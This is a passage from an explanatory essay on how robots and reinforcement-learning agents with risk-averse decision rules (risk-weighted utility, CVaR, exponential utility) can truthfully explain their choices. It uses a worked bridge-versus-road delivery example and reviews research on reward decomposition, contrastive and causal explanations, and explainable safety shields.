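A document robot could have Buchak's kind of caution. Its utility is minus the number of minutes, so every minute counts the same, and its risk function is r(p) = p². The bridge's worst outcome is −40, and the chance of doing 30 minutes better is 0.9, so the bridge scores −40 + 0.81 × 30 = −15.7. The road scores −15, so the robot takes the road, as the robot with exponential utility does.

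Now suppose that each robot has to commit to a route the evening before, when there is only a probability of 0.2 that the trip will be needed at all. If it isn't needed, the delivery time is zero. The bridge now means 0 minutes with probability 0.8, 10 minutes with probability 0.18 and 40 minutes with probability 0.02. The risk-weighted robot scores it at

−40 + 0.98² × 30 + 0.8² × 10 = −4.79,

and the road at −15 + 0.8² × 15 = −5.40. It commits to the bridge.

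The expected-utility robot still chooses the road, whatever the shape of its utility curve. The 0.8 chance of no trip adds the same amount to the expected utility of both options, and the difference between them shrinks to a fifth of what it was but keeps its sign.

The table gives each option's certainty equivalent for each kind of robot. It includes two robots from the earlier examples for comparison.

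| Robot | Trip certain: bridge / road | Choice | Trip 20% likely: bridge / road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 13 / 15 min | Bridge | 2.6 / 3 min | Bridge |
| Exponential utility, g = 0.05 | 15.97 / 15 min | Road | 4.38 / 4.03 min | Road |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 15.70 / 15 min | Road | 4.79 / 5.40 min | Bridge |
| CVaR over the worst tenth | 40 / 15 min | Road | 16 / 15 min | Road |

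The risk-weighted robot switches because of how it weights the outcomes. When the trip is certain, a slow crossing has a probability of 10 per cent but a weight of 1 − 0.81 = 19 per cent. With linear utility, the bridge is worth taking only if that weight is below one in six, so the robot avoids it. When the trip is only 20 per cent likely, every outcome that involves a trip is among the bad ones, so the fast crossing gains extra weight too. The slow crossing then has 11 per cent of the weight that falls on trips, so the robot prefers the bridge. With these numbers, it does so whenever the trip is less than about 85 per cent likely.

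The two robots took the same road on the same morning, but a truthful explanation has to be different for each. "Long delays get worse with every minute" suits the hot-food robot with the exponential curve, and a listener who hears it will correctly expect that robot to choose the road both that morning and the evening before. If the risk-weighted robot gave the same explanation, the listener would wrongly predict its choice the evening before. Someone who saw only that evening's commitment might think the risk-weighted robot was risk-neutral.

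But staying on the road at 20 per cent doesn't prove that an agent maximises expected utility. The robot that minimises CVaR over the worst tenth also stays, but it moves to the bridge once the chance of a trip falls below one in six. With linear utility, CVaR is a special case of Buchak's formula in which r stays at zero up to a probability of 0.9 and then rises linearly to 1. A tester would have to try several probabilities to find out which kind of agent it was. Such tests can only narrow down the rule behind an agent's choices, and inferring utilities from behaviour has further difficulties.

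### What defenders of expected utility reply

One reply is that the outcomes in these examples need fuller descriptions. Someone who gets nothing from L3 gave up a guaranteed million, and may feel regret that a loser in the first pair would not. If "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing", the Allais choices no longer conflict with expected utility. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to their restaurant example, that Kate may value a reliable booking more than Nate does, in which case their utilities differ.

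The same move can make the document robot's choices fit expected utility. If minutes count equally, a 40-minute trip has to carry a penalty worth more than 20 extra minutes when the alternative was a certain 15-minute trip, and less than 20 when the robot committed before knowing whether there would be a trip. A person might feel this difference, but a robot has the penalty only if someone built it in. If its code contains r(p) = p² and no penalty, an explanation that mentions one is made up to fit the choice. The encyclopedia also reports a broader worry, which it credits to Dreier, that finer descriptions of outcomes can make the axioms trivial. If an explainer may always split outcomes further, no choice will count against expected utility.

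The encyclopedia summarises a more systematic version by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson. Their agent can care directly about what would have happened otherwise, or about the chances themselves, and still maximise an expectation. On their account, a cautious agent can truthfully say it chose the option with the highest expected desirability, provided it adds that risk is one of the things it finds undesirable.

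Other defenders accept the independence axiom and call the risk-weighted choice a mistake. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate the axiom with a coin that has already landed but that nobody has looked at. The agent's choice makes no difference if the coin landed on one side, and the agent gets the lottery it picked if it landed on the other, so it should pick the lottery it prefers. This argument is strong when applied to the robot. The route matters only if there is a trip, in which case the robot prefers the road, yet the evening before, it commits to the bridge. By its own score, it would even do better to refuse free advance news of whether the trip was needed, because the news would lead it to take the road. Such changes of plan are the most widely discussed objection to theories like Buchak's.

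Buchak answers that the value of an improvement can depend on where it falls in the gamble. An agent may accept $20 less on tails for $10 more on heads when heads has the worse payoff, but refuse the same trade when tails does, since it would then lower the agent's worst payoff by $20. An agent with linear utility and r(0.5) = 1/3 behaves this way. Expected utility theory rules out this pattern, but Buchak's axioms allow it because they require consistent trades only among gambles that rank the events in the same order. Her agent isn't being pessimistic, because another axiom gives it stable probabilities that don't depend on which events would be good for it.

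An explainer doesn't have to settle which side is right about rationality. If the robot's code applies r, r helped produce the choice, whether or not a better robot would have done without it. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that real people rarely act as expected-utility maximisers and are most often risk-averse, so a system built to choose as its user would may well need a risk-sensitive rule.

### What the explanation may claim

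An explainer who treats utility as a summary of preferences may say that the choice fits the robot's other preferences, and may use the fitted function to predict more of them, but would claim too much by saying the robot chose the road because it had the highest expected utility. If utility measures how much outcomes matter, the explanation may give a reason, but it should say that each extra minute of delay does more harm than the last, so the road does less harm on average. That claim needs evidence about the food or the customer, because a curve in the code doesn't show that delays do harm in this way.

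If the designer specified value and risk aversion separately, as Dyer and Sarin's approach allows, "it had the highest expected utility" is true but leaves out what the listener most likely wants to know. The document robot could instead say that it treats every minute of delay as equally bad and accepts a slightly slower trip to avoid the chance of a very slow one.

It would be false for the risk-weighted robot to say that the road had the highest expected utility. Its utility is linear, so the bridge has the higher expected utility, −13 against −15 for the road. The robot can truthfully say that the road had the highest risk-weighted utility, but few customers would know what that meant. It could instead say that the bridge has a one-in-ten chance of being slow, and that it treated this chance as nearly one in five because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It has to mention both numbers,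 or the customer may conclude that the bridge is slow twice as often as it is. Predicting the robot's other choices also requires the risk function, because the weight of a slow crossing depends on the rest of the gamble.

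## Why do explanations built on averages mislead here, and what can replace them?

Most software that explains sequential decisions justifies an action by the average results the agent expects from it, without using a utility curve or a risk function. This works for a robot that chooses by averages. But a cautious robot that takes the road has picked the route with the worse average, so an explanation based on averages either supports the route the robot rejected or gives no reason for the one it took.

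### Four methods

The simplest method compares action values. If each minute counts as a reward of −1, the bridge has an action value of −13 and the road −15, and a risk-neutral robot can truthfully say that it took the bridge because it is two minutes faster on average. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues object in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019) that action values don't show the reasons for an action. When a car in a racing game swerves, for example, its action values don't show whether the swerve brought it closer to the goal or avoided an obstacle.

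Their alternative, reward decomposition, splits the reward into types that people understand, such as fuel costs and crash penalties. Because the total reward is the sum of the types, the action value is a sum too:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a),

where Q_c(s, a) is the expected return from rewards of type c alone. To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, they subtract the two actions' values type by type. A positive difference is a reason for the preferred action, and a negative one is a reason against it. If there are many types, a "minimal sufficient explanation" gives the fewest reasons in favour that together outweigh all the reasons against. It also gives the fewest reasons against that make every one of those reasons in favour necessary.

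Suppose the delay on a slow crossing is a 30-minute queue. The bridge then takes 10 minutes of driving plus an expected 3 minutes of queueing, while the road takes 15 minutes of driving. The bridge saves 5 minutes of driving and adds an expected 3 minutes of queueing, so a risk-neutral robot can say that the shorter drive outweighs the expected queue.

A cautious robot makes the opposite choice and takes the road, which on average saves 3 minutes of queueing but adds 5 minutes of driving. The reasons in favour add up to less than the reasons against, so there is no minimal sufficient explanation for taking the road. An engineer could produce one by counting each minute of queueing twice, but this would mislead the listener about other choices. Suppose a new route had 10 minutes of driving and a certain 3-minute queue. A robot that counted queueing twice would still take the road, but the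 cautious robot, with g = 0.05, would take the new route because it avoids the risk of a long delay rather than queueing itself.

The values also have to describe the policy the agent follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that an older algorithm fails at this because it learns each type's value as if the agent will later act for that type alone. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its values for that move included both the treasure and gold it could supposedly collect later. Their own algorithm finds the action with the best total, then updates every type's value for that action, and they prove that the values converge to the correct ones. They demonstrate the explanations through case studies meant for experts. In a spacecraft-landing game, for example, the explanations showed that the agent's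 choices depended far more on hints the designers had added to speed up learning than on the penalty for crashing.

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, explain what would happen under a different policy. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method has four steps:

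1. It adds a bonus to the action values of the moves the user asked about, large enough to make the agent prefer them. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the alternative policy gradually returns to the agent's own.
2. It simulates both policies with a model of the environment.
3. It translates the simulated states and actions into terms people understand, such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap".
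4. It lists the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other.

The word "expected" in the title is a little misleading, because when the environment involves chance, the explanation follows a single path that takes the most likely result at each step. On this path the bridge takes 10 minutes, so the contrast would show only that the road takes 5 minutes longer. It would leave out the slow crossing, which is the robot's whole reason for avoiding the bridge. Even over ten independent crossings, the path would contain no slow one, although the chance of at least one is 65 per cent. Van der Waa and colleagues mention the option of building a Markov chain, which keeps all the possible paths with their probabilities, but their templates use the single path.

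The fourth method is for agents with several goals. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, consider a robot that delivers parcels inside a building and tries to limit its travel time, its collisions and its intrusion into private areas. The planner minimises a weighted sum of the three expected costs. For each cost that could be lower, the explainer looks for a policy that lowers it and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy improves one cost without worsening another. It then fills in a template in which the robot says what it could improve, what would get worse, and that the trade isn't worth making. For example, the robot might say that it rejected a route that would save 5 minutes because that route would add 0.4 expected collisions.

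Sukkerd and colleagues tested the effect of contrasting a robot's plan with alternatives on 99 people recruited online, after excluding 7 others for invalid answers. Each participant got a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. Everyone saw the plan and its expected costs, and 50 people also saw the contrasts with alternative plans. Those 50 had about 3.8 times the others' odds of answering correctly, and their confidence was 0.42 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants' odds of answering correctly were about 2.7 times lower when the robot had planned with different priorities from theirs.

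This is good evidence that people understand a trade-off better when they see the rejected alternatives. But the prices applied to expected amounts, so the study did not test whether people can recognise caution. An expected 0.8 collisions could mean an 80 per cent chance of one collision or an 8 per cent chance of ten, and the participants had no reason to treat the two cases differently.

If travel time is the only cost, the method cannot explain why the robot took the road, because the bridge has a lower expected time and no offsetting disadvantage. The designer could add the expected number of slow crossings as a second cost. The robot could then say that the bridge would save 2 minutes on average but add 0.1 slow crossings. That explanation is easy to understand, but it would be faithful only if the planner had used such a cost, with a weight of more than 20 minutes per slow crossing.

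Newer methods still rely on averages. Saulières lists several that combine reward decomposition with other techniques, and finds that explanations of an action's expected outcome mostly describe future states (16 works) or rewards (10). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) explains an action by its expected outcomes at successive times, which can show more of the risk than a single total does. If the outcome is whether the parcel has arrived, its average at any moment is the probability that it has arrived by then. On the bridge route, that probability is 90 per cent after 10 minutes, still 90 per cent after 39, and 100 per cent after 40. The listener can see the risk but still has to guess why the robot found it unacceptable.

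### A causal method with the same equation inside

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for relying on rules of thumb and usually examining only one part of the decision problem. Their own method builds a causal model of the calculation that produced the policy and looks for the inputs that caused the decision. These can be features of the current state, rewards, transition probabilities or the values of future states.

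Roughly, a set of variables counts as a cause of an action if changing the set, possibly along with some other variables, would change the action, and if keeping the set at its actual values would preserve the action even when those other variables change. The set's responsibility is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other variables that also had to change. A variable that can change the action by itself has a responsibility of 1.

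One of their examples shows why explaining a decision by its most likely path can mislead. A robot turns left at a junction. The most likely result, with probability 0.6, leads to a goal with a reward of −50, but the paths to another goal, worth 80, contribute most to the expected value of turning left. Measured the same way, the slow crossing accounts for 4 of the bridge's 13 expected minutes, or 31 per cent, although it happens only 10 per cent of the time.

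Nashed and colleagues also ran two studies with about 200 participants each. In the first, people watched clips of a simulated car and ranked seven explanations of each manoeuvre by how well they would help someone understand it. Participants ranked explanations from the causal method above those from an earlier method that used the same type of information (state features, rewards or transitions). These rankings are evidence of what people prefer, since participants did not have to predict what the car would do next. The study compared the causal method with three earlier methods, but not with reward decomposition or the trade-off method.

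The causal method inherits the risk-neutral assumption from the equation it models:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation, which calculates the value V of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. T is the transition probability, R the reward and γ the discount factor. The sum is an average, and the equation has no variable for risk attitude. Under this model, the delivery robot would take the bridge. Causes can only be drawn from the model for behavior it reproduces, so it could not be used to explain why the robot took the road.

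A designer could repair this by giving the causal model the equation the robot really uses. With C for the cost of a step, the exponential robot's equation is

V(s) = min_a (1/g) ln Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) exp(g [C(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]).

The designer would also have to list g among the possible causes. Nashed and colleagues treat the discount factor as background, because they think people are unlikely to want it as an explanation. If a designer did the same with g, the method could never identify the robot's caution as a cause. If g is included, it has a responsibility of 1, because lowering it far enough, with nothing else changed, makes the robot take the bridge. But the chance of a slow crossing, the length of a slow crossing and the travel time by road each have a responsibility of 1 too. The causal model can show that caution mattered, but the explainer still has to decide how to describe it.

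### Why averages add up and risk doesn't

The methods above can split a decision into steps, costs or types of reward because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the parts are related. Most measures of risk don't have this property.

Suppose the robot has to cross the bridge twice in a day. If slow crossings occur independently, the total is 20 minutes with probability 0.81, 50 minutes with probability 0.18 and 80 minutes with probability 0.01. If they share a cause, such as a traffic jam that lasts all day, the total is 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and 80 minutes with probability 0.1.

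| Measure | One crossing | Twice that figure | Two independent crossings | Two crossings with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13 min | 26 min | 26 min | 26 min |
| CVaR over the worst tenth | 40 min | 80 min | 53 min | 80 min |
| Certainty equivalent, g = 0.05 | 15.97 min | 31.95 min | 31.95 min | 41.35 min |

If the crossings are independent, both are slow on only one day in a hundred, which is a tenth of the worst tenth of days. Only one crossing is slow on the rest of those days, so the CVaR is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 50 = 53 minutes. A robot that added its figures for the separate crossings would claim that the worst tenth of days average 80 minutes, greatly overstating the risk.

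Unlike averages, certainty equivalents don't always add up. They add up exactly for two independent crossings. The exponential of the total delay is the product of the exponentials of the separate delays, and independence makes the average of this product equal to the product of the averages. Taking the logarithm turns that product back into a sum. If the crossings share a cause, the two long delays come on the same day, and adding the separate figures understates the certainty equivalent of the total by 9.40 minutes.

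CVaR does add up when one cause delays both crossings. In *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, which covers how banks measure risk, Tasche (2007) explains that CVaR, which he calls expected shortfall, adds up for quantities that all rise or fall together with a common cause. He suggests dividing the risk of the whole by the sum of the separate risks. This ratio is 53/80, or 0.66, for the independent crossings and 1 for the crossings with a shared cause, where spreading the risk has no benefit.

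A step-by-step explanation can be accurate at every step and still leave out something important. In both cases, the robot could truthfully report a one-in-ten chance of a 30-minute queue at each crossing, but the listener would also need to know whether the queues tend to happen on the same day.

### Splitting off the risk premium

The exponential robot can add one number, the bridge's risk premium, to an explanation based on the average. The premium is 2.97 minutes, which raises the mean of 13 minutes to 15.97. The robot can say, "The bridge takes 13 minutes on average, but it is sometimes very slow, so I count it as nearly 16 and took the 15-minute road."

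Including the premium also fixes reward decomposition in this example. Driving time is certain on both routes, so the whole premium comes from queueing, which the robot counts as 5.97 minutes instead of 3. The road is now 5.97 minutes better on queueing and 5 minutes worse on driving. Because the advantage is larger, the minimal sufficient explanation is that avoiding the queue was worth the longer drive.

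If delays on the two crossings share a cause, the certainty equivalent has three parts: a mean of 26 minutes, 5.95 minutes for the two separate premiums, and 9.40 minutes because the delays come together. The robot can say that it is especially wary that day because a jam would hold it up both times. With many crossings and several partly shared causes, the extra premium can be divided in many ways, so the robot can no longer give such a simple explanation.

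The premium is also hard to picture. No trip takes 15.97 minutes, and a customer could mistake the number for a forecast. It doesn't describe the possible outcomes either. A route that takes either 1.8 or 24.2 minutes with equal probability has the same mean as the bridge and, at g = 0.05, the same premium, but a customer who can wait at most 25 minutes would find that route much safer. The premium also doesn't show whether the caution comes from the growing harm of delay or from a dislike of risk.

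### Naming the switching point

The robot can report how much less cautious it would have to be to choose differently, instead of measuring the premium. Its g would have to fall by about a quarter, from 0.05 to the switching point of 0.037, before it took the bridge. It could tell a customer, "I would have taken the bridge if I were somewhat less careful about long delays."

The customer may find it easier to judge a change in the facts. The exponential robot would take the bridge if the chance of a slow crossing were below 8.2 per cent, or about one in twelve, while a risk-neutral robot would take it at any chance below one in six. The gap between these thresholds shows how cautious the robot is without mentioning g. The table gives similar thresholds for each robot, with one fact changed at a time.

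| Robot | Chance of a slow crossing is below | Slow crossing takes less than | Road takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 16.7% | 60 min | 13 min |
| Exponential utility, g = 0.05 | 8.2% | 36.9 min | 15.97 min |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 8.7% | 36.3 min | 15.70 min |
| CVaR over the worst tenth | 1.7% | 15 min | 40 min |

The robot that minimises CVaR is easy to distinguish, but the exponential and risk-weighted robots are almost impossible to tell apart. Yet those two make opposite choices when they have to commit the evening before and the trip is only 20 per cent likely. A switching point therefore helps a listener predict choices similar to the one the robot has just made, but is less reliable for choices that differ in other ways.

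The switching point can also take a lot of computation to find. At the fork, the bridge's certainty equivalent rises steadily with g while the road's stays at 15, so there is only one switching point. But when both routes are uncertain, the preferred route can change more than once as g rises. In a long task, the planner may have to solve the whole problem again for each value of g, and a different g can change many later actions as well as the one the listener asked about.

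### Contrasting with the risk-neutral choice

A simpler explanation compares the robot's choice with the one it would have made if it considered only the average. To find that choice, the planner solves the problem again with the same probabilities and times but a risk-neutral rule. If the choice changes, the risk attitude is the reason. The robot can then say, "If I looked only at the average time, I would have taken the bridge, which is about two minutes faster on average. I took the road because the bridge has a one-in-ten chance of taking 40 minutes."

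This sentence states what the robot gives up by being cautious and the outcome it avoids, and it works for all three cautious robots in the table. It also distinguishes caution from an error in the robot's estimates. A robot that took the road only because it overestimated the chance of a slow crossing would also take the road under the risk-neutral rule.

The method of van der Waa and colleagues could produce such comparisons if it used the risk-neutral policy as the alternative and its simulation reported all the possible results with their probabilities instead of the most likely path. The explainer would also have to say how long the robot follows the alternative policy, because a robot that is risk-neutral at one fork and cautious afterwards may get different results from one that is risk-neutral throughout.

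The contrast doesn't help when the two rules agree. A robot with g = 0.02 takes the bridge, as a risk-neutral robot would, so the comparison doesn't reveal its mild caution. When the choices differ, the contrast shows that the robot is cautious but not how cautious, so a listener may still mispredict what it will do if the road becomes slower.

User studies also give some reason not to rely on contrasts alone. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, and that complete ones of a reasonable size were never worse. Van der Waa and colleagues showed examples to 82 people, who also preferred explanations with plenty of information, and ones that covered the whole policy rather than a single action. Neither finding is about risk attitudes. But the two routes at the fork have only three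 possible travel times between them, so the robot can easily give all three with their probabilities and then add the contrast.

### Attributing the tail

A robot that minimises CVaR can't add up premiums across independent crossings, but it can say which parts of a journey account for the bad outcomes. Banks do something similar when they assign each department a share of the capital they hold against losses. Tasche's method, the Euler allocation, measures how quickly the total risk changes as one part grows slightly. For CVaR, this gives each part's average loss over the journeys whose total loss falls in the tail.

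Suppose the robot crosses the bridge in the morning and drives the road in the afternoon. The journey takes 28 minutes on average, 13 on the bridge and 15 on the road. On the worst tenth of days it takes 55 minutes, 40 on the bridge and 15 on the road. These last two parts add up to the CVaR. The road takes longer on average, but the bridge accounts for most of the time on a bad day. The robot can say, "On the worst tenth of days this journey takes 55 minutes, and 40 of those are at the bridge."

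For two independent crossings, each accounts for 26.5 of the 53 minutes. This is less than the 40 minutes each would have alone, because the worst days for one crossing are mostly not the worst days for the other. Tasche shows that for measures such as CVaR, a part's contribution never exceeds the risk it has alone. He also shows why it is a mistake to measure a part's contribution by how much the total falls without it. Removing either crossing lowers the CVaR from 53 to 40, so this method would assign each crossing 13 minutes and leave 27 of the 53 minutes unexplained.

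The equal split depends on how the explainer handles ties. Days with exactly one slow crossing make up 18 per cent of all days, but only half of them fit into the worst tenth. Mohammed and Furman (2026), in *A tale of two allocations*, include the same fraction of every tied case, which gives 26.5 minutes for each crossing. If a slow first crossing takes 41 minutes instead of 40, the tie disappears, and the worst tenth consists entirely of days when the first crossing is slow. The first crossing's share rises to 41 minutes and the second's falls to 13. A listener would reasonably conclude that the first crossing is far more dangerous, even though its slow time is only one minute longer.

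A part's share can also be calculated in more than one sensible way. Mohammed and Furman compare two methods. The first divides the part's average time in the tail by the average total time. The second works out the part's share on each bad day and then averages the shares. For the bridge and road over the worst tenth of days, both methods assign 73 per cent to the bridge. Over the worst fifth, half the days take 55 minutes and half take 25. The first method then assigns 62.5 per cent to the bridge and the second 56 per cent, because the first gives more weight to the longest days. Each set of shares adds up to 100 per cent, so a listener cannot tell which method the robot used.

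Tasche's method is harder to apply to the exponential robot. The contributions add up to the total only if the risk measure scales in proportion to the stakes, and the exponential certainty equivalent does not. For a single crossing, the method gives 19.97 minutes, although the certainty equivalent of the whole trip is only 15.97 minutes.

Tail attribution explains what causes the bad days, but not why the robot accepts a longer average journey to avoid them. The robot also has to say that it judges journeys by their worst tenth. Otherwise, a customer who hears that the bridge accounts for 40 of the 55 minutes could fairly ask why the robot gives so much weight to one day in ten.

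## What do existing systems tell people about risk?

A few researchers have built systems that tell people about risk. Most of these systems show how dangerous a situation is, but the level of danger doesn't determine how much the agent will give up to avoid it. At the fork, two robots that assign the bridge the same 10 per cent chance of a slow crossing can still take different routes.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) contains a similar case. A simulated car can take a short route that ends in a crash in about 27 per cent of drives, or a longer, safe detour. The short route has the better average result, so an agent that maximises expected reward prefers it. An agent with a cautious rule, minimising CVaR, rejects the short route only once it knows the crash probability. Before that, it drives unsafely because it relies on a single estimate, which is poor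 when it has seen little of the hazard. A third agent drives safely throughout by applying the same rule to a set of probabilities that fit the data.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes explaining why an agent acts as it does from explaining a prediction of what will happen. Explaining a danger, such as the chance that the bridge will be slow, means explaining a prediction.

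### Explaining a safety filter

The most recent system explains a shield, which is software that blocks actions it rates as too risky and lets a learning agent choose among the rest. Shields are usually large lookup tables. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still described them as a sort of black box for users and left self-explaining shields to future work. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) instead uses small decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions.

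They start with a model of the environment and a rule that the agent must not break, such as "never hit an obstacle". For every state s and action a, they calculate the chance that the agent will break the rule later:

risk(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) risk(s′),

where T is the transition probability and risk(s′) is the lowest chance of a violation that any policy could achieve from state s′. The user sets a threshold ε, and an action counts as safe if its risk is no higher than ε. Each state then falls into one of four classes:

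- Safe: every action is safe.
- Critical: some actions are safe, and the shield blocks the others.
- Dangerous: no action is safe, although the agent hasn't broken the rule yet. The shield allows only the least risky action.
- Unsafe: the agent has already broken the rule.

In one example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle, and an operator asks why it may not keep its speed. A tree of states shows that the situation is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. A tree of actions shows that the car may only brake, because the distance is below 5 metres. If the operator wants more detail, a tree of consequences shows what would happen if the car kept its speed. After one step it would be 2 metres from the obstacle, and it would hit it within two more steps even if it then braked.

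When chance plays a part, the search adds the most likely paths to a violation to the tree of consequences until their combined probability exceeds ε. Rieder and colleagues tried this on a slippery grid with holes, where each move had a 5 per cent chance of slipping in another direction and ε was 7.5 per cent. For one forbidden move, the paths added up to 8 per cent, which is enough to show that the move exceeds the limit. But the search stops there, so the true risk could be well above the 8 per cent shown in the tree.

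All the tests were simulations of the slippery grid, highway traffic or an aircraft taxiing along a centreline. On a three-lane highway with changing speeds, the shield's lookup table had 232,216 entries, and a single decision tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The tree of states had 57 nodes, and the trees of actions averaged about 45. On a two-lane highway with fixed speeds, the tree of states was no smaller than the single tree, and both had 7 nodes. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study to future work, so they haven't shown that people draw the right conclusions from the trees.

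### A threshold as a stated attitude

The user chooses ε, so it represents how much risk they will accept, and it is easy to put into words. Suppose the delivery robot must not get caught in the queue at the bridge. With ε at 7.5 per cent, the shield blocks the bridge, so the robot takes the road and can say, "I never take a route with more than a 7.5 per cent chance of getting stuck." With ε at 15 per cent, the shield allows both routes, and a robot that otherwise minimises average time takes the bridge.

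The threshold also changes the description of the danger. The fork counts as critical for the owner who chose 7.5 per cent and safe for the one who chose 15, although the chance of a queue is the same. A listener who hears only that the fork is "critical" can't tell whether the bridge is unusually dangerous or the owner chose an unusually low threshold.

Planners with user-set limits are not new. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) describes a planner that keeps the probability of failure below a bound, and reports that users typically choose bounds under 1 per cent. That sounds like a complete statement of caution, but it leaves out how bad a failure is. Compare the usual bridge with one that has a 5 per cent chance of taking 100 minutes and otherwise takes 10:

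| | Usual bridge | Rarer but longer queue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a queue | 10% | 5% |
| Time if there is a queue | 40 min | 100 min |
| Mean | 13 min | 14.5 min |
| CVaR over the worst tenth | 40 min | 55 min |
| Certainty equivalent, g = 0.05 | 15.97 min | 43.9 min |
| Shield with ε = 7.5% | Blocks it | Allows it |

The robot with the shield avoids the usual bridge but crosses the one with the longer queue, because the chance of a queue there is below the threshold and its average time is still less than the road's 15 minutes. The exponential robot rates the longer queue as far worse. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines risk as both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm, and limits the CVaR of the cost instead. If the limit were an average of 50 minutes over the worst tenth of trips, the robot could use the usual bridge but not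 the one with the longer queue.

A threshold also doesn't show how much delay the robot would accept to avoid risk. If the road took three hours, the shield would still block the usual bridge, whereas the exponential robot would take it. Below the threshold, the shield ignores risk, so a 7 per cent chance of a queue counts the same as no chance. But if both routes exceed the threshold, it allows only the less risky one, however slow. A listener who knows ε but not these rules could badly misjudge the robot.

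Small risks can also add up past the threshold. The formula assumes the agent will take the safest actions after the current one, but a shielded agent doesn't have to. Suppose the robot comes to ten rivers in a row, each with a safe road and a bridge that has a 5 per cent chance of a queue. The shield allows every bridge because it calculates the risk at each fork as if the robot will use the roads from then on. If the robot crosses all ten bridges, its chance of getting stuck at least once is about 40 per cent. An owner who set ε at 7.5 per cent would probably expect the limit to cover the whole journey.

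### Earlier explanations of danger

Agents could report probabilities long before explainable shields existed. Saulières describes a 2016 method by N. Wang and colleagues that fills sentence templates with information from a planning model. An agent using it can report the probability of different outcomes, or justify its action by citing the expected reward. Only the probabilities would help a cautious robot explain why it took the road.

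*Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (Davoodi and Komeili, 2021) presents a method for explaining which features of a situation lead towards danger. The method uses a log of past runs to build a graph of which situations can follow which. A situation counts as risky if the agent has failed or if no known policy can prevent failure. To explain a moment in a run, the method finds all the situations the agent could reach within a few actions, then fits a linear model that separates the risky ones from the rest. The model's weights show which changes would increase the danger.

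For a simulated two-legged walker, the graph was built from about 600,000 recorded interactions. At one moment, the explanation was that a larger angle and higher speed of the front leg's hip joint would lead to a fall. Plots of how many steps the walker was from the nearest risky situation differed noticeably between three versions with different amounts of training. In a simulated moon landing, the direction of danger reversed partway through one run, when the spacecraft's tilt switched sides.

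Davoodi and Komeili also compared their method with LIME, a general technique that explains a prediction by varying its inputs. On a small map with walls and lava, LIME indicated danger to the right, although a wall blocked that way. Their method found no risky situation within ten moves. They then applied their method to intensive-care records and saw differences between patients who died and those who recovered. They did not claim success, because they had no robust way to validate the result.

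This method explains the environment and is presented as independent of the agent, so it gives the same explanation of a given situation for a reckless agent and a cautious one. In its basic form, the graph records which situations can follow each other but not how often they do, so the slow crossing would be one step from the fork whether its chance was 10 per cent or 90.

### Explanations that include the attitude

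The clearest separation of danger and attitude comes from Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learns the whole return distribution for each action and ranks the actions by

U = α × (mean return) + (1 − α) × (tail return),

where the tail return is a measure of the worst outcomes, such as CVaR. If α is 1, the agent is risk-neutral, and if α is 0, only the tail counts. For each action, a person sees a plot of the learned distribution with the mean, the tail value and U marked on it.

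At the fork, with CVaR over the worst tenth as the tail measure, a robot with α = 0.95 scores the bridge at 0.95 × 13 + 0.05 × 40 = 14.35 minutes and takes it. A robot with α = 0.5 scores the bridge at 26.5 minutes and takes the road. The choice changes at about α = 0.93. Both robots would show the same distributions, and the difference in α explains their different choices.

In their experiments, however, Théate and Ernst measured the tail by value at risk, which makes α harder to interpret. By their definition, the bridge's tail value at the 10 per cent level is 40 minutes if the chance of a slow crossing is 10 per cent, but 10 minutes if the chance is 9 per cent. At 9 per cent, the robot with α = 0.5 would take the bridge even if a slow crossing lasted two hours. A listener who thought α = 0.5 meant the robot weighed the average and the worst cases equally would not expect this.

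Théate and Ernst compared their agent, with α = 0.5, to a standard risk-neutral one in three simulated nine-square worlds. In one, the agent could go to a goal worth about 0.3, or to one worth about 1 with probability 0.75 and about −1 otherwise. Their agent's average return was 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the risk-neutral agent, but its tail value was −0.126 instead of −1.246. In another world, its average return was only 0.014 lower than the risk-neutral agent's, and its tail value was 0.018 instead of −1.03. They call the results a proof of concept, and they didn't test the plots on people.

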